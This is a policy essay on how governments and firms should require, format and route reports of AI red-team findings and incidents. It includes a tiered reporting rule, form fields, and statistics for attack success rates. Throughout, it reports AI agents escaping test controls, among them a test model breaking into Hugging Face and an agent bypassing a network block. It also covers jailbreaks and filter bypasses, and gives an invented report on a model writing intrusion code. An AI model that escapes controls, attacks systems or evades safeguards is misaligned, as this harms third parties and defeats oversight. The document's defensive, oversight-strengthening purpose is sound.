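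The proposal catches a dangerous finding before anyone is hurt and adapts to each model. But a successful attack on a filter usually weakens some claim about the filter, at least slightly. If ten developers each reported 2,000 successful attacks a month and an official spent half an hour on each, the agency would need more than 60 full-time analysts just to read them. The trigger also depends on what the developer chose to claim, so a firm that promised little in its national security case would have little to report.

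### The argument over wide and narrow triggers

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include unexpected results, signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security measures. Any event involving loss of control or deception would have to be reported, but other events could also qualify. They accept that criteria this broad require a simple reporting form, and would keep today's narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. An agency with power to make rules could remove events from the reporting requirement once they became familiar.

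The Frontier Model Forum prefers specific definitions tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, written with help from the firms that will have to report. It is concerned that minor reports would hide the serious ones, and it also points out that firms will interpret a vague definition differently. One company might report every successful attack and another almost none, so differences between their totals would mostly reflect how their lawyers read the definition.

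This is a good objection to Arnold and Llerena's suggested wording. A developer cannot easily know what would change an official's understanding, particularly if it doesn't know what the official has already heard. The objection is much weaker against a wide list of concrete events. "An agent got past a network restriction" is a broad trigger, but two firms would probably apply it in much the same way.

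They disagree mainly over near misses and early warnings, which the Forum would leave mostly to voluntary exchange. The breach makes that hard to accept for agents that escape their controls, because whether an escape does damage depends partly on luck. If California's figures are right, officials also learned about dozens of incidents only after they had begun to investigate. The Forum has the better case for weak attacks on ordinary filters, where a count every few months should be enough.

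The rule should state that voluntary sharing does not trigger a reporting duty, as the Forum warned it must not. When one developer warns another about a new attack, the duty to report should depend only on the finding itself. The firm must still report a finding that was already reportable, but sharing a minor finding does not make it reportable.

Receiving the warning should create no duty for the second developer, but if the developer tries the attack on its own model and gets a serious result, that result counts as its own finding. A firm could avoid this by not trying the attack. The rule can narrow that loophole by requiring a periodic count of how many serious warnings the firm received and how many it tested.

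### Whether unreleased models count

Requiring reports only on released models is simple. Everyone knows the release date, the public can use the model, and the developer has usually finished its tests. Unreleased models change constantly, so a report may describe a version that no longer exists by the time an official reads it. Reports on them may also reveal commercial plans, and a firm might test less if it had to report each early result.

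But OpenAI had not released the model chiefly responsible for the breach. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If these models also speed up the developers' research, the gap between what companies and governments know could widen. A reporting rule that started at release would miss the best models while developers were using them internally.

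Existing law only partly covers unreleased models. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, so delaying release doesn't exempt them. However, they don't have to publish a report on the model's risks until they make the model available to somebody else.

Reporting should cover unreleased models, though not every experimental version needs its own report. It could sensibly start when staff first use a model for real work, or when testers let it run programs or use a network, because from then on it can do damage outside the experiment. Developers could group versions of the same model together, and Arnold and Llerena would also let them anonymise and combine reports so that a firm doesn't suffer for searching thoroughly for problems.

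The rule must also stop firms from avoiding reports by not testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, firms have a reason to skip it or do it badly. The interim duty under Executive Order 14110 had a similar weakness. Developers should at least have to list the in-scope risks they did not test for.

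### After each finding, before release or at intervals

Reporting after each finding is fastest, and lets officials warn other developers or the owner of a threatened system while there is still time to act. But the Forum objects to deadlines that assume a firm has already found the root cause or measured the full impact, because the resulting reports will be either unreliable or very burdensome. Arnold and Llerena propose that where a quick report would interfere with containing the damage, the firm would send a simple notice first and the details once it had dealt with the event, or when officials asked.

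The effect of a deadline also depends on when the clock starts. The proposal for national security cases allows 24 hours from discovery. A Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Neither helps much if discovery is slow. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, gives two examples of delay from 2026. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Mitiga could gain from alarm about such delays, but the problem of slow discovery doesn't depend on its co-founder's account. The clock should start when someone at the firm has reasonable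 grounds to suspect an incident, because a firm that must report only once it is certain could delay confirming its suspicions.

Reporting before release gives officials a natural time to ask questions, and the firm has to collect its test results then anyway. The federal framework for early access to models takes this approach. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who argued that the final period of 30 days would let companies take part without delaying a launch. He also expected the framework to cover only models with a large jump in cyber capability, so many releases would fall outside it.

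Officials use a classified process to decide which models meet the threshold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. The columnist defends some secrecy because the tests may show the government how a model could help with its own cyber operations. A reporting standard can keep the test questions secret, but it should make the threshold public because developers need to know it to comply.

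The main weakness of reporting before release is that it comes too late for models that are dangerous inside the laboratory. It would not have helped with the breach. A launch date also pressures testers to finish, which is one reason METR has argued for periodic reports.

Reports at fixed intervals save staff time and make it easier to see trends, such as a type of attack that works slightly better every quarter. But they are too slow for emergencies. With quarterly reports, a finding waits about six weeks on average, and up to three months, before anyone in government reads it. Since each schedule fails on a different kind of finding, the designer should use all three and choose which applies based on the finding's severity.

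### What federal agencies ask developers to report

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov.

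According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the central term, an "SI control incident", means that one or more agents took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The breach easily fits the main definition, which requires no proof that the agents deceived OpenAI or that the risk of catastrophe had increased.

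After an incident, the agencies ask a developer to do the following:

- notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those who were not its final target
- meet any legal duty to report, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement
- then voluntarily tell CAISSI, NIST's testing centre, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near misses
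- concentrate in those voluntary reports on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as on any system it compromised
- share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The request for an explanation is the most useful addition. An ordinary cybersecurity report would describe how an intruder got into Hugging Face but might not explain why a model that had been given a test attacked a company.

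The practices leave out most red-team findings, however. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. When a tester tricks a model into giving dangerous advice, she is the adversarial source, so her finding is not a control incident, however serious. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to write guidance on attacks on AI systems, possibly with a second part on misuse and malfunction, and to study what AI incident reports should contain. For now, a designer can borrow the federal definition for agents but needs another reporting trigger for dangerous capabilities and broken safeguards.

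### A sample rule with three tiers

The rule below covers the four subjects suggested earlier and serious surprises. It applies to unreleased models once staff use them for real work or testers let them run programs or use a network. The deadlines are judgements, since no one has yet compared different deadlines for AI findings. A designer should expect to change them after a year of reports.

A firm must send an urgent notice within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that people outside the firm are in danger. Such dangers include an agent breaking into somebody else's system, the theft of model weights, and an unfixed attack that gets a released model to give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. The notice needs to include only the model's name, what seems to have happened, whether it is continuing, who may be affected and whom to call. The firm should not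 have to explain the cause.

A firm must submit a full report within 30 days of an urgent notice. It must also submit one within 30 days of confirming that a model has a dangerous capability in one of the four subjects, that an attack has defeated a safeguard the firm relies on to prevent serious harm, or that an agent has got past a control without being told to. If the firm plans to release the model sooner, the report is due before release. The report is required even if no harm has occurred.

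A firm must file a summary every three months, even if it has no findings. The summary gives the number of lesser findings and near misses, the number of tests behind them, and a list of the risks the firm did not test.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to send an urgent notice once it had reason to connect the attack with its own test. That notice would have come at most a few days before the company went public on 21 July. More importantly, the rule would have required OpenAI to write a full report, and it would have produced a record of the other escapes before a state attorney general had to ask for one.

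Five invented findings show where the boundaries lie.

| Finding | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A homework helper reveals an answer when a tester asks for a play, in 30 of 100 attempts | None | The risk is outside the scope; the firm fixes it and keeps its own record |
| A released chatbot gives an amateur substantial help with growing a dangerous pathogen, in 12 of 50 attempts, and the firm has no fix | Urgent notice, then full report | Anyone who discovers the attack could use it today |
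| The same attack works equally well on an unreleased model that 40 employees use for research | Full report | The capability is dangerous, but the public cannot reach it |
| An agent in a training run gets around a network block and looks up the weather | Full report | It defeated a control without instruction, although it harmed nobody |
| A tester notices a wrongly set permission that could have let an agent out, before any agent has used it | Periodic summary | It is a near miss, and the firm has closed the gap |

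Developers would probably object most to filing a full report when an agent left its test environment only to check the weather. The report could be short, since there is no victim and little damage to describe. But the agent got out by a route its operators believed they had closed, and another agent could use the same route to do something worse.

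## Writing a report that others can compare and use

Under the sample rule, a firm has 30 days to turn a serious finding into a full report. The official who reads it has never used the model and may need to compare the report with another developer's. If both reports give little more than a success rate, she cannot repeat either test or tell which model is safer. A 2024 hacking conference in Las Vegas gave some idea of what else she would need.

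### What counted as proof at DEF CON

At DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judging panel's perspective. Participants filed 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The host, a volunteer group called AI Village, was also trying out parts of a largely untested process for disclosing AI flaws.

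The panel applied three criteria. A flaw had to matter, the evidence had to support it, and the behaviour had to contradict OLMo's documentation. The last criterion works only if the developer has said what the model is for. A participating policy researcher noticed that OLMo's very broad documentation seemed to endorse using it for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up, and the panel then changed the documentation to rule out that use.

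The panel sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the participant had shown only one example of a known type of failure, which could have been a fluke. One security engineer kept submitting single prompts that got past the filter and grew frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then created two prizes, $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence that the model failed systematically. By the end of the first day, it had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which are attacks that hide the user's harmful purpose, because participants could mass-produce them. The engineer learned to build larger cases and earned $2,350.

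The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the attempts that had worked. This was sensible, since spot checks found several reports whose claims did not match their own data. But participants could not label each answer as safe or unsafe, a feature that McGregor and colleagues think would have strengthened the evidence more than any other.

The panel also found a problem with the test itself. OLMo ran with a separate filter called WildGuard, which gave weaker protection than the panel expected. The organisers had connected the filter so that it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants did not know about it. Readers of a report that named only the model would have blamed OLMo for how the organisers connected the filter.

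### FLARE-AI and reports from outsiders

Several people from the DEF CON project later helped build FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. Work on the tool began with a survey of 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security bodies and incident databases (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The shortest form, which OpenAI runs through the company Bugcrowd, had 7 fields. The longest had 53 and belonged to ATLAS, a project on attacks against AI at the US research organisation MITRE.

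A long form helps the recipient sort reports by urgency but discourages people from filing them. Many of the forms still lacked fields for basic facts. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model's version and whether the reporter had used a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms had only a field for the model's name or a box for free text. Only two had a field for whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, which a developer would want to know before deciding how quickly to respond.

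Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had security researchers file reports on real flaws from their own earlier work. People who report flaws mostly wanted a shorter form, while people who receive the reports wanted more detail. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows the extra ones only when they are relevant.

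The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which fields appear next.

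FLARE-AI produces reports in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it and link it to other records. If a report names a model, the software can suggest the model's developer, security bodies and incident databases as recipients. The reporter then decides who gets the report.

Most of the routing is still only planned. When the tool launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

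FLARE-AI is for people who report flaws in deployed systems. A company's internal test results need further fields, such as what happened with the filters off and how the developer repaired the flaw. Longpre and colleagues also say they did not design the tool for compliance reporting. Their example of a finished report rates a flaw's severity as "high" and its prevalence as "uncommon", without giving a number of attempts. An outsider may not be able to do better, but a firm that has run 10,000 attempts would omit most of what it knows if it gave only such ratings. The format has an optional place for statistics.

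### Templates written with developers in mind

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* looked at six exercises, most of them by large developers, and found no standard way of disclosing the results. The developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three. They usually gave costs when they hired crowdworkers, but not when they used experts.

It proposes a bank of questions to answer before, during and after testing. Beforehand, the team records which version it will test, which safeguards are in place, why it chose a particular threat, and how much risk is acceptable. During testing, it records who the testers are, what they may do, and whether their time and computing power match a real attacker's. Afterwards, it records what the testing cost, who may read the results, and who is responsible for the repairs. These questions fill many of the gaps in an outsider's form. But the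 question bank is a planning guide and sets no format for the answers, so two firms could answer every question honestly and still leave a reader unable to compare their results.

The European Union has something closer to a company template. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code are mandatory. The Model Report describes the model and how it behaves, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and gives the results of each evaluation and how testers ran and scored it. It also covers safeguards and the work of outside evaluators. Developers include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which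 makes it harder to show officials only flattering ones.

A Model Report covers every serious risk from a model, so readers can easily miss a single finding. A designer could avoid this by having developers attach each finding as a separate record, in the same format they use for urgent cases.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct on advanced AI. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This is a good way to compare company policies, but a firm could truthfully answer that it red-teams every model before release without giving any test results.

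International standards bodies have not finished a standard for AI red teaming. ISO/IEC (2025) published a general specification on testing AI systems in November 2025. The part on red teaming became a work item in April 2025, and ISO/IEC plans to include definitions, types of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out tests. DIN, the German standards body, also lists it at that early stage (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). A companion document on systems that generate text may be more useful for reporting, because ISO/IEC plans to cover how to interpret and document results. A working group has prepared a draft of this document.

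In the United States, NIST published a report in November 2026 on its May workshop about managing AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, participants recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, consistent terms, and better preservation of evidence. They pointed out that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators cannot count on reproducing an incident later. The workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, listed seven existing resources that participants could build on. According to MeriTalk, NIST's planned study of incident reporting will cover how existing guidance on information sharing could handle technical evidence.

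The recommendation came from participants and concerned incidents, so it doesn't commit NIST to a format for red-team findings. Incident reports and red-team reports still need much of the same information. If a firm records the model, version, safeguards and evidence in the same way for both, it won't have to start again when a test becomes an incident, as one did in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The fields

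A designer can take the machine-readable format from FLARE-AI, the planning details from the question bank and the random samples from the EU. The table adds what a company knows about its own tests. "Restricted" means the company puts the information on a separate sheet for named recipients.

| Field | What the firm writes | Why the reader needs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact name and build, test dates, whether the public can use it | A later version may behave differently | Required |
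| Access route | Website, programming interface, another firm's product or internal tool | Each route may have its own filters and instructions | Required |
| Safeguards | Which were on or off, and how they connect to the model | A small change in the connection can change the result | Required; detailed settings restricted |
| Threat studied | Who the attacker is, what he wants and what he can already do | The same answer may help a novice and be useless to an expert | Required |
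| Testers | Number, skills, hours, tools and instructions | A novice's failure after an hour proves very little | Required, without names |
| Attempts | Number of different requests, tries at each, and successes for each | The reader cannot interpret a percentage without them | Required |
| Definition of success | The rule, who or what applied it, and how often that judge was wrong | A strict rule and a loose one give different rates | Required |
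| Severity | The worst realistic harm to one person and to society | Officials must decide what to read first | Required |
| Transfer | Other models tried, with results, or a reasoned guess | Other developers may need a warning | Required; "unknown" allowed |
| Attack and answers | Exact wording, full logs and five random samples | An expert needs them to reproduce the finding | Restricted |
| Fix | What changed, when, and who is responsible | A finding without an owner may stay open | Required; "none known" allowed |
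| Retest | The old attack and new variations, with the same counts | A fix may stop only the wording the tester first used | Required once a fix exists |
| Remaining doubt | What nobody tested and what could still go wrong | The reader needs to know the limits of the evidence | Required |
| Cost | Staff hours and computing used | Agencies can estimate the burden of their own rule | Optional |
| Anything else | Free text | Some findings won't fit the other fields | Optional |

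A report should describe the threat and the testers together. Suppose three skilled hackers spend a month getting a model to produce attack code. Their success is weak evidence that a teenager could do the same in a free afternoon, though it may be strong evidence that a criminal gang could. A firm worried about novices should include some among its testers and record what they could do without the model.

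Reports should rate severity separately for individuals and for society, a distinction that academics suggested during the FLARE-AI consultation. A single overall score would hide the difference. For example, a model that flatters its users may do only slight harm to each of them but serious harm across a hundred million conversations.

Software companies can usually fix a security flaw with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) suggest recording such a weakness as a general class, with each working attack on a particular system as a separate case under it. They compare this to existing software security catalogues. A form could have one entry for the class, such as attacks that disguise a request as fiction, and another for the case, such as a particular attack on one version of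 the model. The firm could close the case when its filter stops the attack and leave the class open. If there is no fix, the firm should say what it has done to make the attack harder or limit the damage. Sinha and colleagues add that these flaws may need longer disclosure deadlines and coordination among more organisations.

Firms should keep a log of every attempt even if they send only totals. The DEF CON panel used Inspect, a data format from the British government's AI institute, to keep a consistent record of inputs, results and settings. Most participants preferred a simpler web page that produced the record for them. A company's engineers probably would too, so the testing software should fill in as much of the form as possible.

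### What no successes can prove

Suppose a firm repairs a filter and then tries the old attack 200 times without success. It has good evidence that the attack rarely works, but it hasn't shown that the attack never works. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − p)^200. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

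(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the attack works in no more than about 1.5 per cent of attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is an easier way to get almost the same limit.

Even at a success rate of 1.5 per cent, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to get through. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p at 1.5 per cent and 100 attempts, that chance is about 78 per cent. A test of 200 attempts with no successes cannot rule out a risk that high, though the true figure may be far lower, or even zero.

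| Attempts without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound for an attacker with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | more than 99% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Automated tests can reach 6,000 attempts fairly easily, but human experts cannot. A firm that relies on experts should therefore state the bound and explain what else would stop a persistent attacker, such as suspending an account after several blocked requests.

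The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent and similar to what a real attacker would do. If a tester sends the same sentence 200 times, she learns very little about how the filter handles other requests. Two hundred differently worded requests are better evidence, though they may still reflect her habits and blind spots.

### Why two firms' success rates cannot be compared

Two equally safe models can have very different reported attack success rates if firms count attempts differently. One firm might count every attempt separately and report a rate of 2 per cent. Another might try each request 25 times, count the request as a success if any attempt works, and report 40 per cent. If every attempt has a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 25 is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40 per cent.

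Published research sometimes compares success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new attack method and 31 per cent for an older one on the same model. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and picked the one that a scoring program rated most harmful, but for the older method they generated only one. A request that works just 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two medical treatments by measuring two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

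They also gave a Llama 2 model 160 requests, 50 times each, without any clever attack but with a setting that made its answers more varied. It complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 attack methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but repetition seems to explain much of the success.

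An official can't use the formula to convert an average success rate per attempt into the share of requests that work at least once, because some requests succeed more often than others. Suppose ten requests each succeed 10 per cent of the time. After 50 attempts at each, nearly all of them will have worked at least once. If instead one request always succeeds and the other nine never do, the average is still 10 per cent per attempt, but only one request in ten will have worked after 50 attempts. The form therefore needs the count for each request.

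The choice of requests also affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that the study of 17 methods had treated as forbidden. They judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten would score very badly despite only one clear violation.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and firms often give this job to another AI model. Judges make two kinds of mistake. They can miss a real success or count a harmless answer as one. If *a* is the true success rate, the expected rate in the report is:

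(share of real successes the judge catches × *a*) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly counts × (1 − *a*))

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look much worse. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each model. On the first, the judge catches 90 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30 per cent of the harmless answers as successes, so the reported success rate is 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the harmless answers, so the reported rate is 46 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models. Firms should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model, and report how often it misses successful attacks and how often it counts harmless answers as successes.

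With these details, an official can at least see why two rates differ. Ranking the models requires running the same requests on both, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for success. A firm usually cannot correct the comparison later unless it kept detailed logs.

### A completed report

The developer, model and results below are invented. The finding falls in the full-report tier of the sample rule because the attack defeated a safeguard the firm relies on and because staff already use the model for real work.

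| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron 2, build 2.0.14, from Fenwick AI. Unreleased; 40 staff use it for research. Tested 2–20 November 2026 |
| Access route | Internal programming interface, with the settings planned for release |
| Safeguards | Refusal training on throughout. Tests run with the output filter on and then off. The filter blocks the whole answer |
| Threat studied | A person with basic programming skills who wants to break into a small organisation's server through a publicly known weakness |
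| Testers | Two professional security testers and one novice programmer; 90 hours in total. They knew that a filter existed but not how it worked |
| Attempts | 200 different requests, one attempt at each. Filter on: 46 successes (23%). Filter off: 171 successes (86%) |
| Definition of success | The answer contained code that worked against a deliberately weak server in a closed laboratory. A program ran the code; a person checked 40 results and disagreed with none |
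| Severity | Serious for each organisation affected, and possibly for society if many attackers used the method. No known harm so far |
| Transfer | No successes in 50 attempts on Heron 1, the firm's released model. Not tried on other developers' models, but the method does not depend on anything specific to Heron |
| Attack and answers | On the restricted sheet, with logs and five random samples |
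| Fix | Filter retrained on 27 November. The head of product security is responsible |
| Retest | Old attack: no successes in 200 attempts. New variations, by a tester who had not seen the fix: 9 successes in 200 attempts (4.5%) |
| Remaining doubt | Nobody tested languages other than English, or compared novices with and without the model. The firm plans to suspend accounts after five blocked requests but has not tested this |
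| Cost | 90 testing hours and 35 hours of analysis and writing |
| Anything else | The novice had more success than either professional with the filter on. The firm does not know why |

The new variations matter more than the first line of the retest, which would have made the problem look solved if Fenwick had reported it alone. With a 4.5 per cent success rate per attempt, an attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, assuming every attempt had the same chance. The model's readiness for release therefore depends heavily on the account suspensions, which are untested. An official with this page could ask about them before the launch.

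The comparison with the filter off also shows that the model could usually write the code, so almost all the protection came from the safeguards. If somebody stole the model's weights and ran it without the filter, that protection would largely disappear.

The entry about the novice may turn out to be the most interesting line, or a fluke. No other field has room for it.

### Whether a form narrows the testing

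Firms that have to fill in a fixed form may test only what it covers. A tester whose manager has to report a success rate may spend the week on attacks she can count. She might not ask whether hospital staff will trust the model too much, or whether anyone reads the alerts from its filter.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming has already narrowed in this way. They say it began as an exercise in critical thinking and that companies have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. They want teams to start when a company is still deciding whether it needs AI for the job, and to include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where people will use the system. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which described the planning stage. The teams may have planned without writing about it, but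 a reader cannot tell how they chose what to attack.

These problems arose without a standard form, so the absence of one does not guarantee imaginative testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. At DEF CON, most participants tried to get past the filter even though the organisers gave them little direction. The sample rule requires a list of untested risks, which would at least show an official where the gaps were.

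It would not fill them, though, and some of the danger is real. A firm that expects officials to compare its success rate with a rival's has a reason to move staff from open-ended exploration to whatever lowers the rate. The designer can reduce this pressure by requiring full counts for known types of attack but accepting one well-documented example of anything new, with "1" in the box for attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming is meant to prove that a failure can happen, not to measure how often. For example, a single instance was enough to show that an agent could leave its test environment to check the weather.

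The DEF CON panel made a similar division with its $50 and $500 prizes. Its experience with jailbreaks suggests that if any single example counts as new, firms and outside testers can overwhelm an agency with minor variations. A single example should therefore qualify only if the firm can say how it differs from the classes already on record.

Firms could also reserve perhaps a fifth of their testing hours for unscripted work, and state in the testers field how many hours they spent on it. The agency should compare the free-text entries once a year. If, for example, six developers have all written about novices who do better than experts, the form needs a new field, which should probably replace an old one.

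## Choosing who receives a report and who else may see it

Fenwick AI, the invented developer of Heron 2, has finished its report on an attack that gets the model to write code for breaking into servers. A regulator that receives the report may open a case against the company. If only other developers receive it, no official will know about the attack. If Fenwick publishes the full report, anyone can use the attack. Fenwick should probably send the full report to a government testing body, let that body pass a trimmed version to other developers, and publish a summary by a fixed date.

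### Five kinds of recipient

The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has yet compared these recipients on the same findings.

| Recipient | Expertise | Independence | Power to punish | Secrecy | Ability to warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Strong on the law, mixed on attacks | Independent of firms | Yes | Good, but a finding may become evidence | Strong |
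| Government testing body, such as CAISI or UK AISI | High; staff can repeat the attack | Needs firms' goodwill to get access to models | No | Good | Good within government, weaker outside it |
| Vulnerability coordinator, such as CERT/CC | High on software, less proven on AI models | Independent of firms, but needs public money | No | Long practice with unfixed flaws | Strong; this is its main job |
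| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | High; members build the models | Low; members run it | No legal power | Good among a few members | Strong for members, weak for everyone else |
| New clearinghouse | Has to hire experts | Depends on its founding rules | Depends on its founding rules | Unproven | Potentially the widest |

A regulator can force a firm to act on a finding, but that power gives the firm's lawyers a reason to write as little as possible. A testing body cannot fine anyone, so a firm has less to lose by describing a result it only half understands. The body's staff can also tell whether the result is alarming. But a testing body that depends on developers for access may be slow to criticise them.

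Existing reporting channels narrow the choice of recipient. Developers that have signed the EU's code already send Model Reports to the AI Office, so choosing a different first recipient in the EU would mostly add work. In the United States, federal agencies already ask developers to voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA when an agent escapes its controls. Extending that channel to cover dangerous capabilities and broken safeguards would be simpler than creating a new one.

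### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best established channel for findings about AI models runs between companies. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them signed its sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts the exchange to members and gives examples of what they may share:

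- weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, manipulated inputs and poisoned training data
- threats, such as who might try to steal or tamper with a model, and by what route
- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act without supervision.

Heron's finding would qualify both as a weakness and as a capability of concern, but Fenwick is not a member.

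The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. Members may use a shared finding to detect threats, monitor for misuse, prepare for incidents and look for the same weakness in their own systems. They may also use it to improve safeguards, design evaluations, conduct safety research, write internal safety policies and train models more safely. Training is the closest of these to ordinary product work, and the Forum gives a narrow example of it, in which a member generates artificial training data to close a known safety gap. Using a rival's jailbreak in an advertisement would not fall under any of the nine uses.

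Limits of this kind make it easier for competitors to talk. The Forum says it also built legal and technical protections for intellectual property and antitrust compliance. Its first exchanges were modest briefings for researchers at other firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that, by February 2026, members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. It has not published how many findings were shared, how many members tested them or how long fixes took. These figures would not help an attacker, and without them outsiders cannot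 tell how often members share information.

Government is not a party to the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and to explore channels to governments, and some members brief agencies separately. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that policymakers should strengthen existing channels before building new ones, because trusted relationships work faster. He also asked for clearer rules on when information that a firm volunteers to an agency might become public (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He is probably right about speed, but he runs one of the channels he wants to strengthen, and that channel leaves out every developer that hasn't joined.

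ETV Bharat (2026) relays a report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all Forum members, want to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The authority would set practical standards for the companies' public safety promises. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself, so it is too early to plan on sending it findings.

### SAFE and the failures of AI agents

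The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would admit many more organisations than the Forum does. Nvidia announced the alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face helped write the first draft of the proposal, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which compares SAFE to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems.

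SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, make sure affected organisations hear about them, and look for failures that recur across companies. Reviewers would examine the whole system around a model, including its tools, its monitoring and the people who run it. They would try to learn from failures without assigning blame, then publish tests and recommendations for others to use. No single company would control the findings, and the same process would apply to open and proprietary systems.

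The draft also sets deadlines. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would:

- notify affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days
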